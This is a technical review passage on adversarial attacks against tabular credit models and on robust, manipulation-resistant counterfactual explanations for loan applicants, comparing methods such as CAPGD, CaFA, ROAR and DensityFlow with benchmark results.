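*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers with 61 attacks on tabular models. Of the 19 attacks that use gradients, 13 adapt a method designed for images, usually by adding a repair step or a penalty for broken rules. The review suggests that small adjustments like these may often be enough. But the details of the adjustment matter a great deal, since CPGD and CAPGD, two adaptations of the same image attack, gave very different results on loan data.

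### Penalties, evolution and repair

Both start from projected gradient descent (PGD). This image attack repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the model's error, and pulls the record back when it gets too far from the original. CPGD and CAPGD turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and grows as the record moves further from obeying it. They then look for the record x′ that maximises

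error(x′) − sum of penalties(x′)

Suppose a lender's file lists an applicant's income, total debt and debt-to-income ratio. She earns 30,000 and owes 12,000, so the ratio is 0.4. If the attack raises her income to 40,000 but leaves the ratio alone, the file is inconsistent, because the ratio should now be 0.3. The penalty could be the gap of 0.1, and the attack can use the penalty's gradient to adjust the features and close the gap.

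A penalty discourages broken rules but doesn't prevent them, so CAPGD also repairs the record after every step. If a rule defines a feature by a formula, CAPGD recalculates that feature from the others. Here, that sets the ratio to 0.3. The repair doesn't cover rules such as "open accounts can't exceed total accounts", which still depend on the penalty.

CAPGD also halves its step size only when progress stalls, whereas CPGD shrinks it on a fixed schedule. CAPGD searches once from the original record and once from a random record nearby, so it is less likely to get stuck among invalid records.

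MOEVA uses the same penalties without gradients, so it also works on tree ensembles. It evolves a population of records towards three objectives: a low probability for the correct class, a short distance from the original, and a low total penalty. MOC, the evolutionary counterfactual search, works much like this but minimizes the distance to real records instead of the penalty for broken rules. MOEVA finds more adversarial examples than CAPGD but takes about 75 times as long. Simonetto and colleagues therefore combine them in CAA, which runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only where CAPGD fails.

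All of these attacks need someone to write the rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov et al., 2025) instead learns them from the data. It looks for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that should never occur. The Adult data, for example, record each person's education both as a name and as a number, so two people with the same education name should never have different education numbers.

CaFA first runs a version of PGD made for tables. A SAT solver, a close relative of the SMT solver in MACE, then adjusts the altered record to obey the learned rules, within a limit on how many features may change. This repair can undo the attack because the rules don't constrain the model's decision. CaFA therefore counts a success only if the final record both obeys the rules and is misclassified by the model. On three datasets and two kinds of neural network, it succeeded more often than earlier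 attacks while making fewer and smaller changes. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) later used CaFA to attack models trained on Adult and two other tables.

### Results on the LCLD loan data

The main credit dataset for these attacks is LCLD, which holds 1,220,092 Lending Club loan records. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) include it in *TabularBench*, a benchmark of attacks on models for tabular data, where it has 28 features and nine non-linear rules. The attacks alter records to try to get approvals for people whom the model should refuse. *Robust accuracy* is the share of these people whom the model still refuses after the attack. An altered record that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack.

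Older attacks had almost no effect under this standard. Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural networks that correctly refused between 66% and 70% of these people. CPGD didn't lower that share for any network, and LowProFool, an attack from 2019, lowered it for only one, by 0.3 percentage points. CAPGD lowered the share to between 0.2% and 55.5%, depending on the network.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) added tree ensembles and two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The foundation models are large networks trained in advance on synthetic tables. They classify new records by comparing them with labelled examples that the user supplies, without further training. The last column below, calculated from the others, gives the share of correctly refused people for whom CAA found a valid record that the model approved.

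| Model | Type | No attack | After CAPGD | After CAA | Refusals reversed by CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | Neural network | 66.0% | 56.1% | 52.6% | 20% |
| Random forest | Trees | 64.6% | – | 27.5% | 57% |
| TabICL | Foundation model | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% | 83% |
| XGBoost | Trees | 67.9% | – | 10.3% | 85% |
| TabPFNv2 | Foundation model | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 85% |
| TabTransformer | Neural network | 70.2% | 36.9% | 5.6% | 92% |
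| VIME | Neural network | 67.1% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 96% |
| TabNet | Neural network | 67.5% | 7.3% | 0.3% | Nearly 100% |
| RLN | Neural network | 68.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 100% |

The foundation models were about as easy to attack as XGBoost. STG and RLN were almost equally accurate before the attack, so accuracy did not predict these differences in robustness. STG learns to switch off unneeded features, which may leave an attacker fewer useful features to change. Its resistance is probably real, because records that fooled the other models rarely fooled STG either.

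These attacks may rarely change categories, if at all, because they limit the Euclidean distance between the original and altered records to 0.5. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that switching a one-hot category produces a large, fixed distance. If the entries run from 0 to 1, that distance is √2 (about 1.41), so a limit of 0.5 rules out every change of category. Djilani and colleagues found that raising the limit to 1 made little difference to the foundation models on LCLD, but on this scale a limit of 1 would also rule out such changes.

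Small differences in the table probably mean little, because CAPGD left TabTransformer with a robust accuracy of 27.1% in its original test and 36.9% in this one.

Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025) measured how badly attacks break the rules in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*. Their own method, CARDIFF, alternates between PGD steps and a repair by a diffusion model, a type of generator trained to turn noisy records into realistic ones. They added up the squared violations of six rules on LCLD:

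| Attack | Robust accuracy | Rule violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CAPGD broke the rules most, which is odd because it repairs its records. Squaring may explain part of this, since a few large violations could dominate the total. The robust accuracy here may also count invalid records as successes, unlike in TabularBench, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. CARDIFF came closest to obeying the rules, but an average violation of 1.8 doesn't show how many records would pass a strict check.

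Cordy co-authored TabularBench, CAPGD, the foundation-model study, CARDIFF and the 2025 review, so nearly all of this evidence comes from one research group. An independent test on LCLD would be valuable.

### A change nobody notices and a change somebody can make

In images, an attack is imperceptible if people can't see the difference. A loan officer can read every number in a file, so this definition doesn't carry over. Ballet and colleagues proposed another in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019), the paper that introduced LowProFool. They assume that the officer looks mainly at the important features, so a change is harder to notice if it affects features that matter less. If δⱼ is the change in feature j and vⱼ is that feature's importance, the visibility of the whole change is

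√(Σ (vⱼ · δⱼ)²)

LowProFool searches for the least visible change that flips the model's decision, where visibility is the size of the change multiplied by the feature's importance. For the invented lender that gives a point for each pet, suppose open loans have an importance of 0.9 and pets 0.1, and both have a range of 10. Closing two loans or adding two pets would each get our applicant approved, and each is a change of 0.2 after dividing by the range. Closing the loans has a visibility of 0.18 and adding the pets has a visibility of 0.02, so LowProFool would add the pets.

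An explanation should do nearly the opposite, because the applicant needs to hear about the loans. Visibility depends on who checks the file, and actionability on what the applicant can do:

| Change to the file | Would an officer notice? | Could the applicant make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Close two loans | Yes | Yes |
| Remove a past default | Yes | No |
| Add two pets | Probably not | Yes |
| Lower her age by one year | Probably not | No |

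Importance weights may not capture what people notice. Simonetto and colleagues observed in 2024 that nobody had tested the proposed definitions of imperceptibility on people. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) compared five attacks on four numerical measures, such as how far the altered records were from the rest of the data. LowProFool did worst among the three attacks that have no fixed distance limit, although it was designed to be imperceptible. Ballet and colleagues acknowledged that LowProFool had trouble with discrete features.

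He et al. call an altered record imperceptible if it is statistically indistinguishable from real ones. They compress the record with an autoencoder and alter the compressed version, as CCHVAE and NAE do. Their definition of imperceptibility is close to plausibility, so it suits both attacks and counterfactual explanations, although an attacker wants a typical record only to avoid suspicion.

### Learned rules for counterfactuals

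Missing rules have repeatedly caused errors in counterfactual methods, such as Russell's contradictory HELOC explanation and the impossible actions that Kothari and colleagues found. Learning rules from the data could reduce such errors, and a solver like the one in MACE could take the learned rules as extra clauses.

The learned rules would need checking before being used in explanations, because a false rule does more harm there than in an attack. Suppose nobody under 25 in the data has a mortgage, and CaFA learns that this combination is impossible. An attacker would miss only a few attacks, but a 24-year-old applicant might miss the only change that would get her the loan, and the solver would wrongly "prove" that she has no recourse. The CaFA paper reports that its rules are sounder and more complete than those in earlier work. Broadly, this means that they forbid fewer real records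 and catch more impossible ones, and the first of these matters more for explanations.

If each person appears only once in the data, rules learned from it also won't include limits on change over time, for example that age can only rise or that a past default can't disappear. The lender would still have to write those rules by hand.

Djilani and colleagues didn't use CaFA on LCLD because its rule-learning step doesn't work with too many rules. LCLD has only nine written rules, so they presumably meant the number of rules CaFA would learn.

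CaFA's results come from attacks, not explanations. The counterfactual methods in earlier sections use written rules or learn which records are common, as Parmentier and Vidal do with an isolation forest. A simple first test would be to learn rules from HELOC and check how many of Kothari and colleagues' written rules are among them.

### Attacks as a search for counterfactuals

With a few changes, an attack like CAA could find counterfactuals. It succeeds if it finds any valid record within the distance limit, while an applicant wants the nearest one. A lender could repeat the attack with smaller and smaller limits, as MACE does, or undo unnecessary changes afterwards. The attack would also have to cover applicants whom the model refuses by mistake. The LCLD tests attack only correct refusals, so they leave out these applicants, who have the strongest claim to an explanation.

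Read this way, the last column of the LCLD table measures coverage. CAA found a nearby counterfactual that obeyed the rules for every correctly refused person under RLN, but for only a fifth under STG. We don't know how many of these people could have made the changes.

Researchers have already tried parts of this transfer. For tree ensembles, the same integer program can compute both attacks and counterfactuals for applicants. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks and gradient-based counterfactuals change features in much the same order.

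Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) go further in *Boundary on the Table*, although they present their method purely as an attack. It needs only decisions from the model and handles numbers and categories together:

1. It makes larger and larger legal changes until the decision changes.
2. It repeatedly halves the gap between the last record with the old decision and the first with the new one.
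3. It moves features back towards their original values one at a time, and keeps each move only if the new decision holds.

This attack is effectively a counterfactual search. Kazoom and colleagues report success rates above 90% on a range of models. The result isn't necessarily the nearest counterfactual, because changing two features together might have given a nearer one. The method also measures distance with SHAP scores, so a change counts as larger if the feature has more influence on the model. For an explanation, a lender should replace these weights with ones that reflect how hard each feature is for the applicant to change. An auditor should also count the queries needed to calculate SHAP scores, which can be many.

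Attacks might also help auditors because an altered record that causes an error in one model often causes an error in another. Djilani and colleagues altered LCLD records using only VIME and then tested them on TabPFNv2. TabPFNv2's robust accuracy fell to 9.9%, almost as low as under a direct attack. An auditor could therefore search on a substitute model and use the lender's model only to check the results. This would not work for every model, since the same records lowered STG's robust accuracy only from 66.0% to 62.1%.

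Lenders that need proof that no nearer counterfactual exists would still have to use the exact solvers.

### One benchmark for both fields

TabularBench provides the data, the written rules and more than 200 trained models, and publishes a ranking under fixed conditions. Researchers often test counterfactual methods on differently prepared data, so a similar benchmark could make those methods easier to compare.

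To rank counterfactual methods, the benchmark would have to include everyone the model refuses, mark the features that applicants can change, and record the distance to each answer. It should still count invalid answers as failures. Its non-linear rules would usefully test the integer programs in earlier sections, which need linear rules. But only one of its five datasets, LCLD, covers credit, because few public tables come with enough information about how their features relate. *TabAttackBench* (2025), another benchmark for tables, is also about attacks.

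Pawelczyk and colleagues' study comes closest to a joint test, but it imposed no rules between features. Simonetto and colleagues found that, for models not trained for robustness, robustness to attacks that ignore such rules was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obey them. Similarly, a counterfactual method that does well when every change is allowed may do badly when its answers have to be possible, which is a reason to repeat Pawelczyk and colleagues' comparison with rules.

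### What a change costs an attacker

An attack limited only by distance assumes that the attacker is willing to make any change within the limit. An alternative from research on recourse is to give each change a cost, as Ustun and colleagues do in their integer program.

Several attacks already use this idea. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a method by Kireev and colleagues that draws a graph in which each point is a possible record and each line is an allowed change with a price. The search finds the cheapest route to a record that changes the decision. Kazoom and colleagues write the general goal of such attacks as minimising

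cost of the change − value of the new decision

If a loan is worth 1,000 to an attacker, a change that costs 1,500 isn't worth making, however small it looks in the data. An attack on a credit-scoring system by Ghamizi and colleagues (2020) also counts the attacker's gain from overdrafts, but someone has to set the weight of each objective by hand.

CaFA changed fewer features than earlier attacks and still succeeded more often, which is some evidence that accounting for the effort of each change needn't make attacks weaker. But estimates of how hard changes are for applicants would not suit every attacker. Earning an extra 20,000 is much harder than earning an extra 10,000, while typing either figure into a form takes the same effort. A lender worried about false applications would have to estimate the difficulty of forging a payslip, and the chance of getting caught, instead of the difficulty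 of earning the money. It would also have to leave out features that it calculates from its own records, because an applicant can't type those in.

Measuring a change by the effort and money it takes an applicant fits better when people really do change something to get approved, such as getting two pets. The lender could then use this measure to find other features like pets, where an easy, inexpensive change reverses a refusal without making repayment more likely.

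## Counterfactuals that must survive retraining and manipulation

Suppose our applicant follows the lender's advice, closes two of her three loans and applies again a year later. By then, the lender has retrained its model on newer data, and each thousand of income adds 0.09 to the score instead of 0.1. She earns 30,000 and has one loan, so she scores 2.7 − 1 + 0 − 2 = −0.3, and the lender refuses her again.

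The advice was about her loans, and the weight on loans hasn't changed, but she fails because the advice brought her to a score of exactly 0, which left no margin for a change elsewhere in the formula. Nearest counterfactuals always have this weakness when features can vary smoothly. If a raise took her past the threshold, a slightly smaller raise would also be enough, so the larger one wouldn't be the nearest. Whole-number features sometimes leave a margin by accident. Someone who earns 36,000 and can change only her loans must also close two of three, and she then scores 0.6 under the old model and 0.24 under the new one.

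### Preparing for the worst retrained model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed ROAR, a search for changes that would still work after the model's weights shift a little. Let w be the weights, δ a change to them, Δ the set of changes the lender considers possible, and c the cost of moving from x to x′. ROAR looks for the x′ that minimises

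max over δ in Δ of [loss(f with weights w + δ, at x′) + λ · c(x, x′)]

The loss is high when the shifted model would refuse x′. Δ can limit how far each weight moves, or the overall size of the change. ROAR alternates between two steps until the objective stops improving:

1. Find the allowed change in the weights that hurts the current x′ most.
2. Move x′ a little in the direction that lowers the objective under those weights.

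The procedure comes from adversarial training, which prepares a model for attacks. In adversarial training, the inner step alters people's records to cause the most errors, and the outer step adjusts the model's weights. ROAR swaps these, altering the weights in the inner step and adjusting the person's record in the outer step.

Suppose the lender expects the weight on income to stay between 0.09 and 0.11 and the other weights not to move. The worst case for our applicant is then 0.09:

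| Change | Score at 0.10 | Score at 0.09 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close two loans | 0 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Earn 20,000 more | 0 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Close two loans and earn 3,400 more | 0.34 | 0.006 | 0.234 |
| Earn 25,600 more | 0.56 | 0.004 | 0.256 |
| Close all three loans | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Up to rounding, the third option is the nearest that survives, and it is 17% farther away than the original advice. Raising income alone requires a larger change because a higher income gives the uncertain weight more influence on the score.

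ROAR would handle this example poorly. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes that ROAR's objective must be differentiable in the applicant's record. Like any other gradient search, it can therefore end at 1.3 loans. A lender with a linear model has a simpler option if no feature can be negative. The worst case then always uses the lowest allowed value of every weight, so the lender can put those values into the integer program of Ustun and colleagues and get whole-number answers.

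### What the protection costs

Upadhyay and colleagues computed counterfactuals for one model, trained a second on changed data, and checked whether the second model classified them favorably. They used German Credit before and after its coding errors were corrected, 2,102 small-business loans in California from different years, and records of 649 students at two Portuguese schools. ROAR allowed each weight to shift by up to 0.1, with numeric features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that a retrained logistic regression classified favorably, with the average distance in brackets.

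| Data | Wachter and colleagues | Ustun and colleagues | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 54% (1.02) | 53% (0.85) | 94% (3.13) |
| Small-business loans | 31% (3.57) | 16% (1.50) | 98% (3.14) |
| Students | 29% (8.37) | 43% (5.29) | 67% (10.88) |

On German Credit, ordinary counterfactuals remained valid after retraining slightly more than half the time, as one would expect if retraining moves the threshold towards people as often as away from them. The rate was lower for business loans, which suggests that the model changed mostly in one direction.

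Upadhyay and colleagues say that ROAR achieves this without substantially increasing costs, but its counterfactuals on German Credit were about three times as far away. They also prove an upper bound on the extra cost, but at 95% confidence one term of that bound alone is 1.22 times the largest possible distance between two records, so the bound is of very little use to applicants.

For neural networks, ROAR uses a linear approximation of the model near the applicant. With this approximation, only 78% of its counterfactuals on German Credit were valid even before retraining.

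*Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports that ROAR's advice changed at least half of the features and was up to 30 times as far from a person's original features as the advice from the paper's own method. With a neural network on COMPAS, the average distance was greater than that between the two most distant people in the data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ROAR, because the paper tests whether advice still works when people follow it imprecisely, which ROAR was not designed for. Even so, advice that takes people outside the range of the data is useless, even if it is robust to other changes.

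ROAR isn't guaranteed to find the nearest robust record, so some of the extra distance may come from its search rather than from the robustness requirement. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) proposes new algorithms for ROAR's framework. The paper also describes RoCourseNet, which trains the model and the robust advice together.

For advice to be robust, the applicant must make larger changes so that the advice still holds if the lender retrains its model. Under Wachter and colleagues' proposal, the lender would have to honour its counterfactual even after the model changed, so the burden would fall on the lender instead. This seems fairer if the promise has an expiry date, because the lender alone decides when to retrain.

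### When equally good models disagree

A promise binds only the lender that made it. If our applicant takes the advice to another lender, that lender may refuse her because it uses a different model, even if the model is just as accurate. Researchers call the existence of several equally accurate models that give different decisions *model multiplicity*.

*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that models' predictions differ most where the training data include few people. Its method, DensityFlow, therefore steers counterfactuals towards parts of the data with many people. The method has three components.

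The first is a substitute classifier that learns the usual classes plus an extra one, "noise", from records drawn evenly at random. If training succeeds, its scores satisfy

score for "approved" − score for "noise" = log(density of approved people at x) + constant

This works because the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds between the classes. Noise is equally common everywhere, so the odds vary only with the density of real people. If approved people are 20 times as dense at one record as at another, the score difference is 3.0 higher at the first record.

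The second component is a generator that moves the applicant's record along a continuous path. Its training penalises paths that miss the desired class, travel far, or end where data are sparse. The third component queries the real models only at the endpoints of these paths and adjusts the substitute to match their average output. This keeps the number of queries low and requires no access to the models' internals.

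Tan and colleagues tested the advice on seven models of different types, including a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network. All seven were 69.6% to 72.0% accurate on HELOC. The table shows the average share of counterfactuals that a model accepted, with the distance in brackets. BetaRCE moves an existing counterfactual to a more stable place, and argumentative ensembling picks from counterfactuals made separately for each model.

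| Data | DensityFlow | BetaRCE | Argumentative ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90.1% (1.60) | 75.2% (2.61) | 65.9% (1.92) |
| COMPAS | 72.9% (1.18) | 59.2% (1.41) | 61.0% (1.54) |
| HELOC | 75.7% (1.81) | 76.5% (1.64) | 66.2% (3.09) |

DensityFlow is clearly ahead on Adult and COMPAS but not on HELOC, the only credit dataset in the test. On HELOC, a randomly chosen model from the seven would still refuse an applicant who made the recommended changes about a quarter of the time. The share of applicants whom all seven models would accept can't be higher than the average acceptance rate and is probably much lower.

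The test also seems to have included only people whom all seven models classified correctly. If so, it left out everyone the models already disagreed about, and those people probably need robust advice most.

Density is a useful but weak guide to where models disagree. On Adult, the models disagreed about twice as much in the sparsest fifth of the data as in the densest fifth, but the rank correlation between sparseness and disagreement was only about 0.2 on each of the four real datasets. Removing the density component lowered acceptance from 90.1% to 81.5% on Adult and from 75.7% to 71.8% on HELOC. Tan and colleagues also warn that historical data may contain few members of some groups. For members of those groups, moving to where the data are dense could mean becoming more like the majority.

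### What a small shift means for a category

The applicant's record can change too. If her income falls by 1,000 before she reapplies, closing two loans leaves her at 2.9 − 1 − 2 = −0.1, even under the old model. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) argues that if recourse is a kind of contract, the advice should work for every record the applicant might plausibly have, called the *uncertainty set*. It shows that the advice that requires the least change does not meet this standard. It also finds that robust advice is easier to provide when the model relies more on features people can change.

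The uncertainty set for income can be a range such as 29,000 to 31,000, but a job has no such range. With one-hot encoding, every other job is equally far away, so a radius includes either none of them or all of them.

DensityFlow avoids one-hot encoding by placing the categories of each feature at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1. After the search, it picks the category nearest to the final point. Three jobs would all be equally far apart, but with eight, neighbours are 0.77 apart and opposites 2, so the arbitrary order of the jobs determines which changes count as small. This encoding may help a generator learn, but a lender can't use it to judge which changes are likely.

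It is probably better to list the likely changes. The lender might decide that a self-employed applicant could become unemployed within the year, a change that would lower our applicant's score by a point. She would then need changes worth three points instead of two, such as closing all three loans, at a distance of 0.3. The list should also include changes that tend to occur together, since someone who loses her job usually loses income too. If the list is short, the lender can test every record on it, as Kothari and colleagues do with reachable sets. Certified regions for tree ensembles offer similar protection, but only while the model stays the same.

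Retraining causes less difficulty here, because the weight on a category is still a number. ROAR's limits on weight changes can cover a drop from 1 to 0.9 in the job term for salaried applicants, for example, but not a lender splitting "self-employed" into two new categories.

### Models that only look fair

Regulators and researchers use counterfactuals to check whether a model treats groups equally. If refused women need much larger changes than refused men to be approved, the model offers women worse recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest lender could pass such a check while still giving one group much easier recourse.

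They trained neural networks whose counterfactuals had about the same cost for both groups. After a particular small change to the favoured group's records, the same search found counterfactuals with a much lower cost. Their illustration changes a man's age by half a year. The table shows average costs in two datasets. The disadvantaged group is mostly black communities in Communities and Crime, which describes American communities, and women in German Credit.

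| Data and search | Disadvantaged group | Favoured group | Favoured group after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
| Communities and Crime, DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |
| German Credit, Wachter and colleagues | 5.65 | 5.08 | 3.16 |
| German Credit, DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 3.38 |

Across four search methods, the change reduced the effort needed for recourse by a factor of 1.8 to 20, and the manipulated models were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. The manipulation also worked in three of four tests that included categorical features. In most comparisons, the effort required of the two groups was more similar under the manipulated model than under an honestly trained one, so an auditor might even have preferred the manipulated model.

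The change wasn't always tiny, since for two of the methods on German Credit it totaled more than two standard deviations across seven features. The lender must also know which search the auditor will use, although Slack and colleagues point out that auditors often publish their tests.

### Would exact search remove the problem?

The manipulation works because gradient searches can get stuck in a local minimum, and a small change in the starting point can lead to a different minimum. MACE doesn't use gradient search. Slack and colleagues call for explanations that are guaranteed to be optimal.

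Such a guarantee would defeat this particular trick. The 1.76 in the table is the distance from the *original* records to the nearby counterfactuals, so those counterfactuals existed all along. An exact search from the original records would have reported an average distance of at most 1.76 instead of 35.31. More generally, moving a record by some distance changes the distance to its nearest counterfactual by no more than that amount. A lender that secretly adjusted men's records by 0.1 could bring their nearest counterfactuals closer by at most 0.1.

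But exact search is hard to apply to these models. The networks had four layers of 200 units, and MACE was already very slow with 20 units in total. A faster solver might often return "unknown". For tree ensembles, exact search takes seconds, so an auditor has little reason to rely on anything weaker. Slack and colleagues did not test whether a lender could manipulate trees in the same way.

When exact search is too slow, the auditor can add random noise to the starting point. In the worst case in the table, this reduced the hidden advantage from a factor of 20 to 1.2, while starting from a completely random record left it at 4.3. Smaller models were also harder to manipulate, but they were less accurate.

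Computing the distance exactly doesn't make the whole explanation trustworthy. Two applicants with almost identical records can get different advice when several counterfactuals are about equally near, and the lender chooses the distance measure and which answers to disclose. Exact counterfactuals are also the most vulnerable to retraining, because they cross the decision boundary by the smallest margin. An auditor should therefore measure fairness with the nearest counterfactual, while an applicant may be better off with one slightly farther away.

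### When the lender trains against attacks

A lender worried about false applications may use adversarial training. It chooses a radius ε and trains its model to give the right answer for every record within ε of each person in the data. If this works, a correctly refused applicant has no counterfactual within ε. Suppose distance is the largest change in any one feature and ε is 0.15. If our applicant was correctly refused, earning 10,000 more and closing one loan, which is a distance of 0.1, would no longer get them approved.

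Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured this effect on German Credit, Adult and a bail dataset. They call the bail dataset COMPAS, but their description of it, 18,876 defendants in state courts between 1990 and 2009, doesn't match the Broward County file. They trained logistic regressions and small neural networks with ε from 0 to 0.3, then ran four counterfactual methods on them, including ROAR. As ε grew, counterfactuals got farther from the original inputs and the methods found fewer valid ones, with average validity falling to zero for ε above 0.2.

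That zero doesn't prove that refused applicants had no recourse. Krishna and colleagues gave each method limited computing resources, so a search may have stopped before finding any. An exact solver could show whether recourse existed. Their theorems limit the difference between the two models' costs but don't show which is higher. The theorem for linear models also starts from the mistaken formula in the preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues. The experiments are better evidence that costs rise, and the geometry gives a good reason to expect it.

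The German Credit and Adult datasets have both numerical and categorical features, but the study measured the effort of changing them by Euclidean distance, which poorly reflects how hard it is to change jobs. Ordinary adversarial training also protects against records that no applicant could have, such as one with 1.6 loans. Training only against attacks that keep the data valid might protect the lender with less burden on honest applicants.

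Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (*Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, 2023) object to using the same radius for everyone. Adaptive training gives each person in the data a separate radius, which grows when an attack within it fails and shrinks when one succeeds. People close to the threshold therefore get a small radius and can still reverse the decision with a small change. In their experiments, this made models more robust with little effect on how much people had to change to get a favorable decision.

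Hardy and colleagues also argue that harder recourse isn't always a loss, since some easy recourse only fools the model. Adaptive training doesn't separate such changes from real improvements, because it considers only whether a change reverses the model's decision. If having two pets were enough to get an applicant near the threshold approved, her small radius could let that change keep working along with the useful ones.
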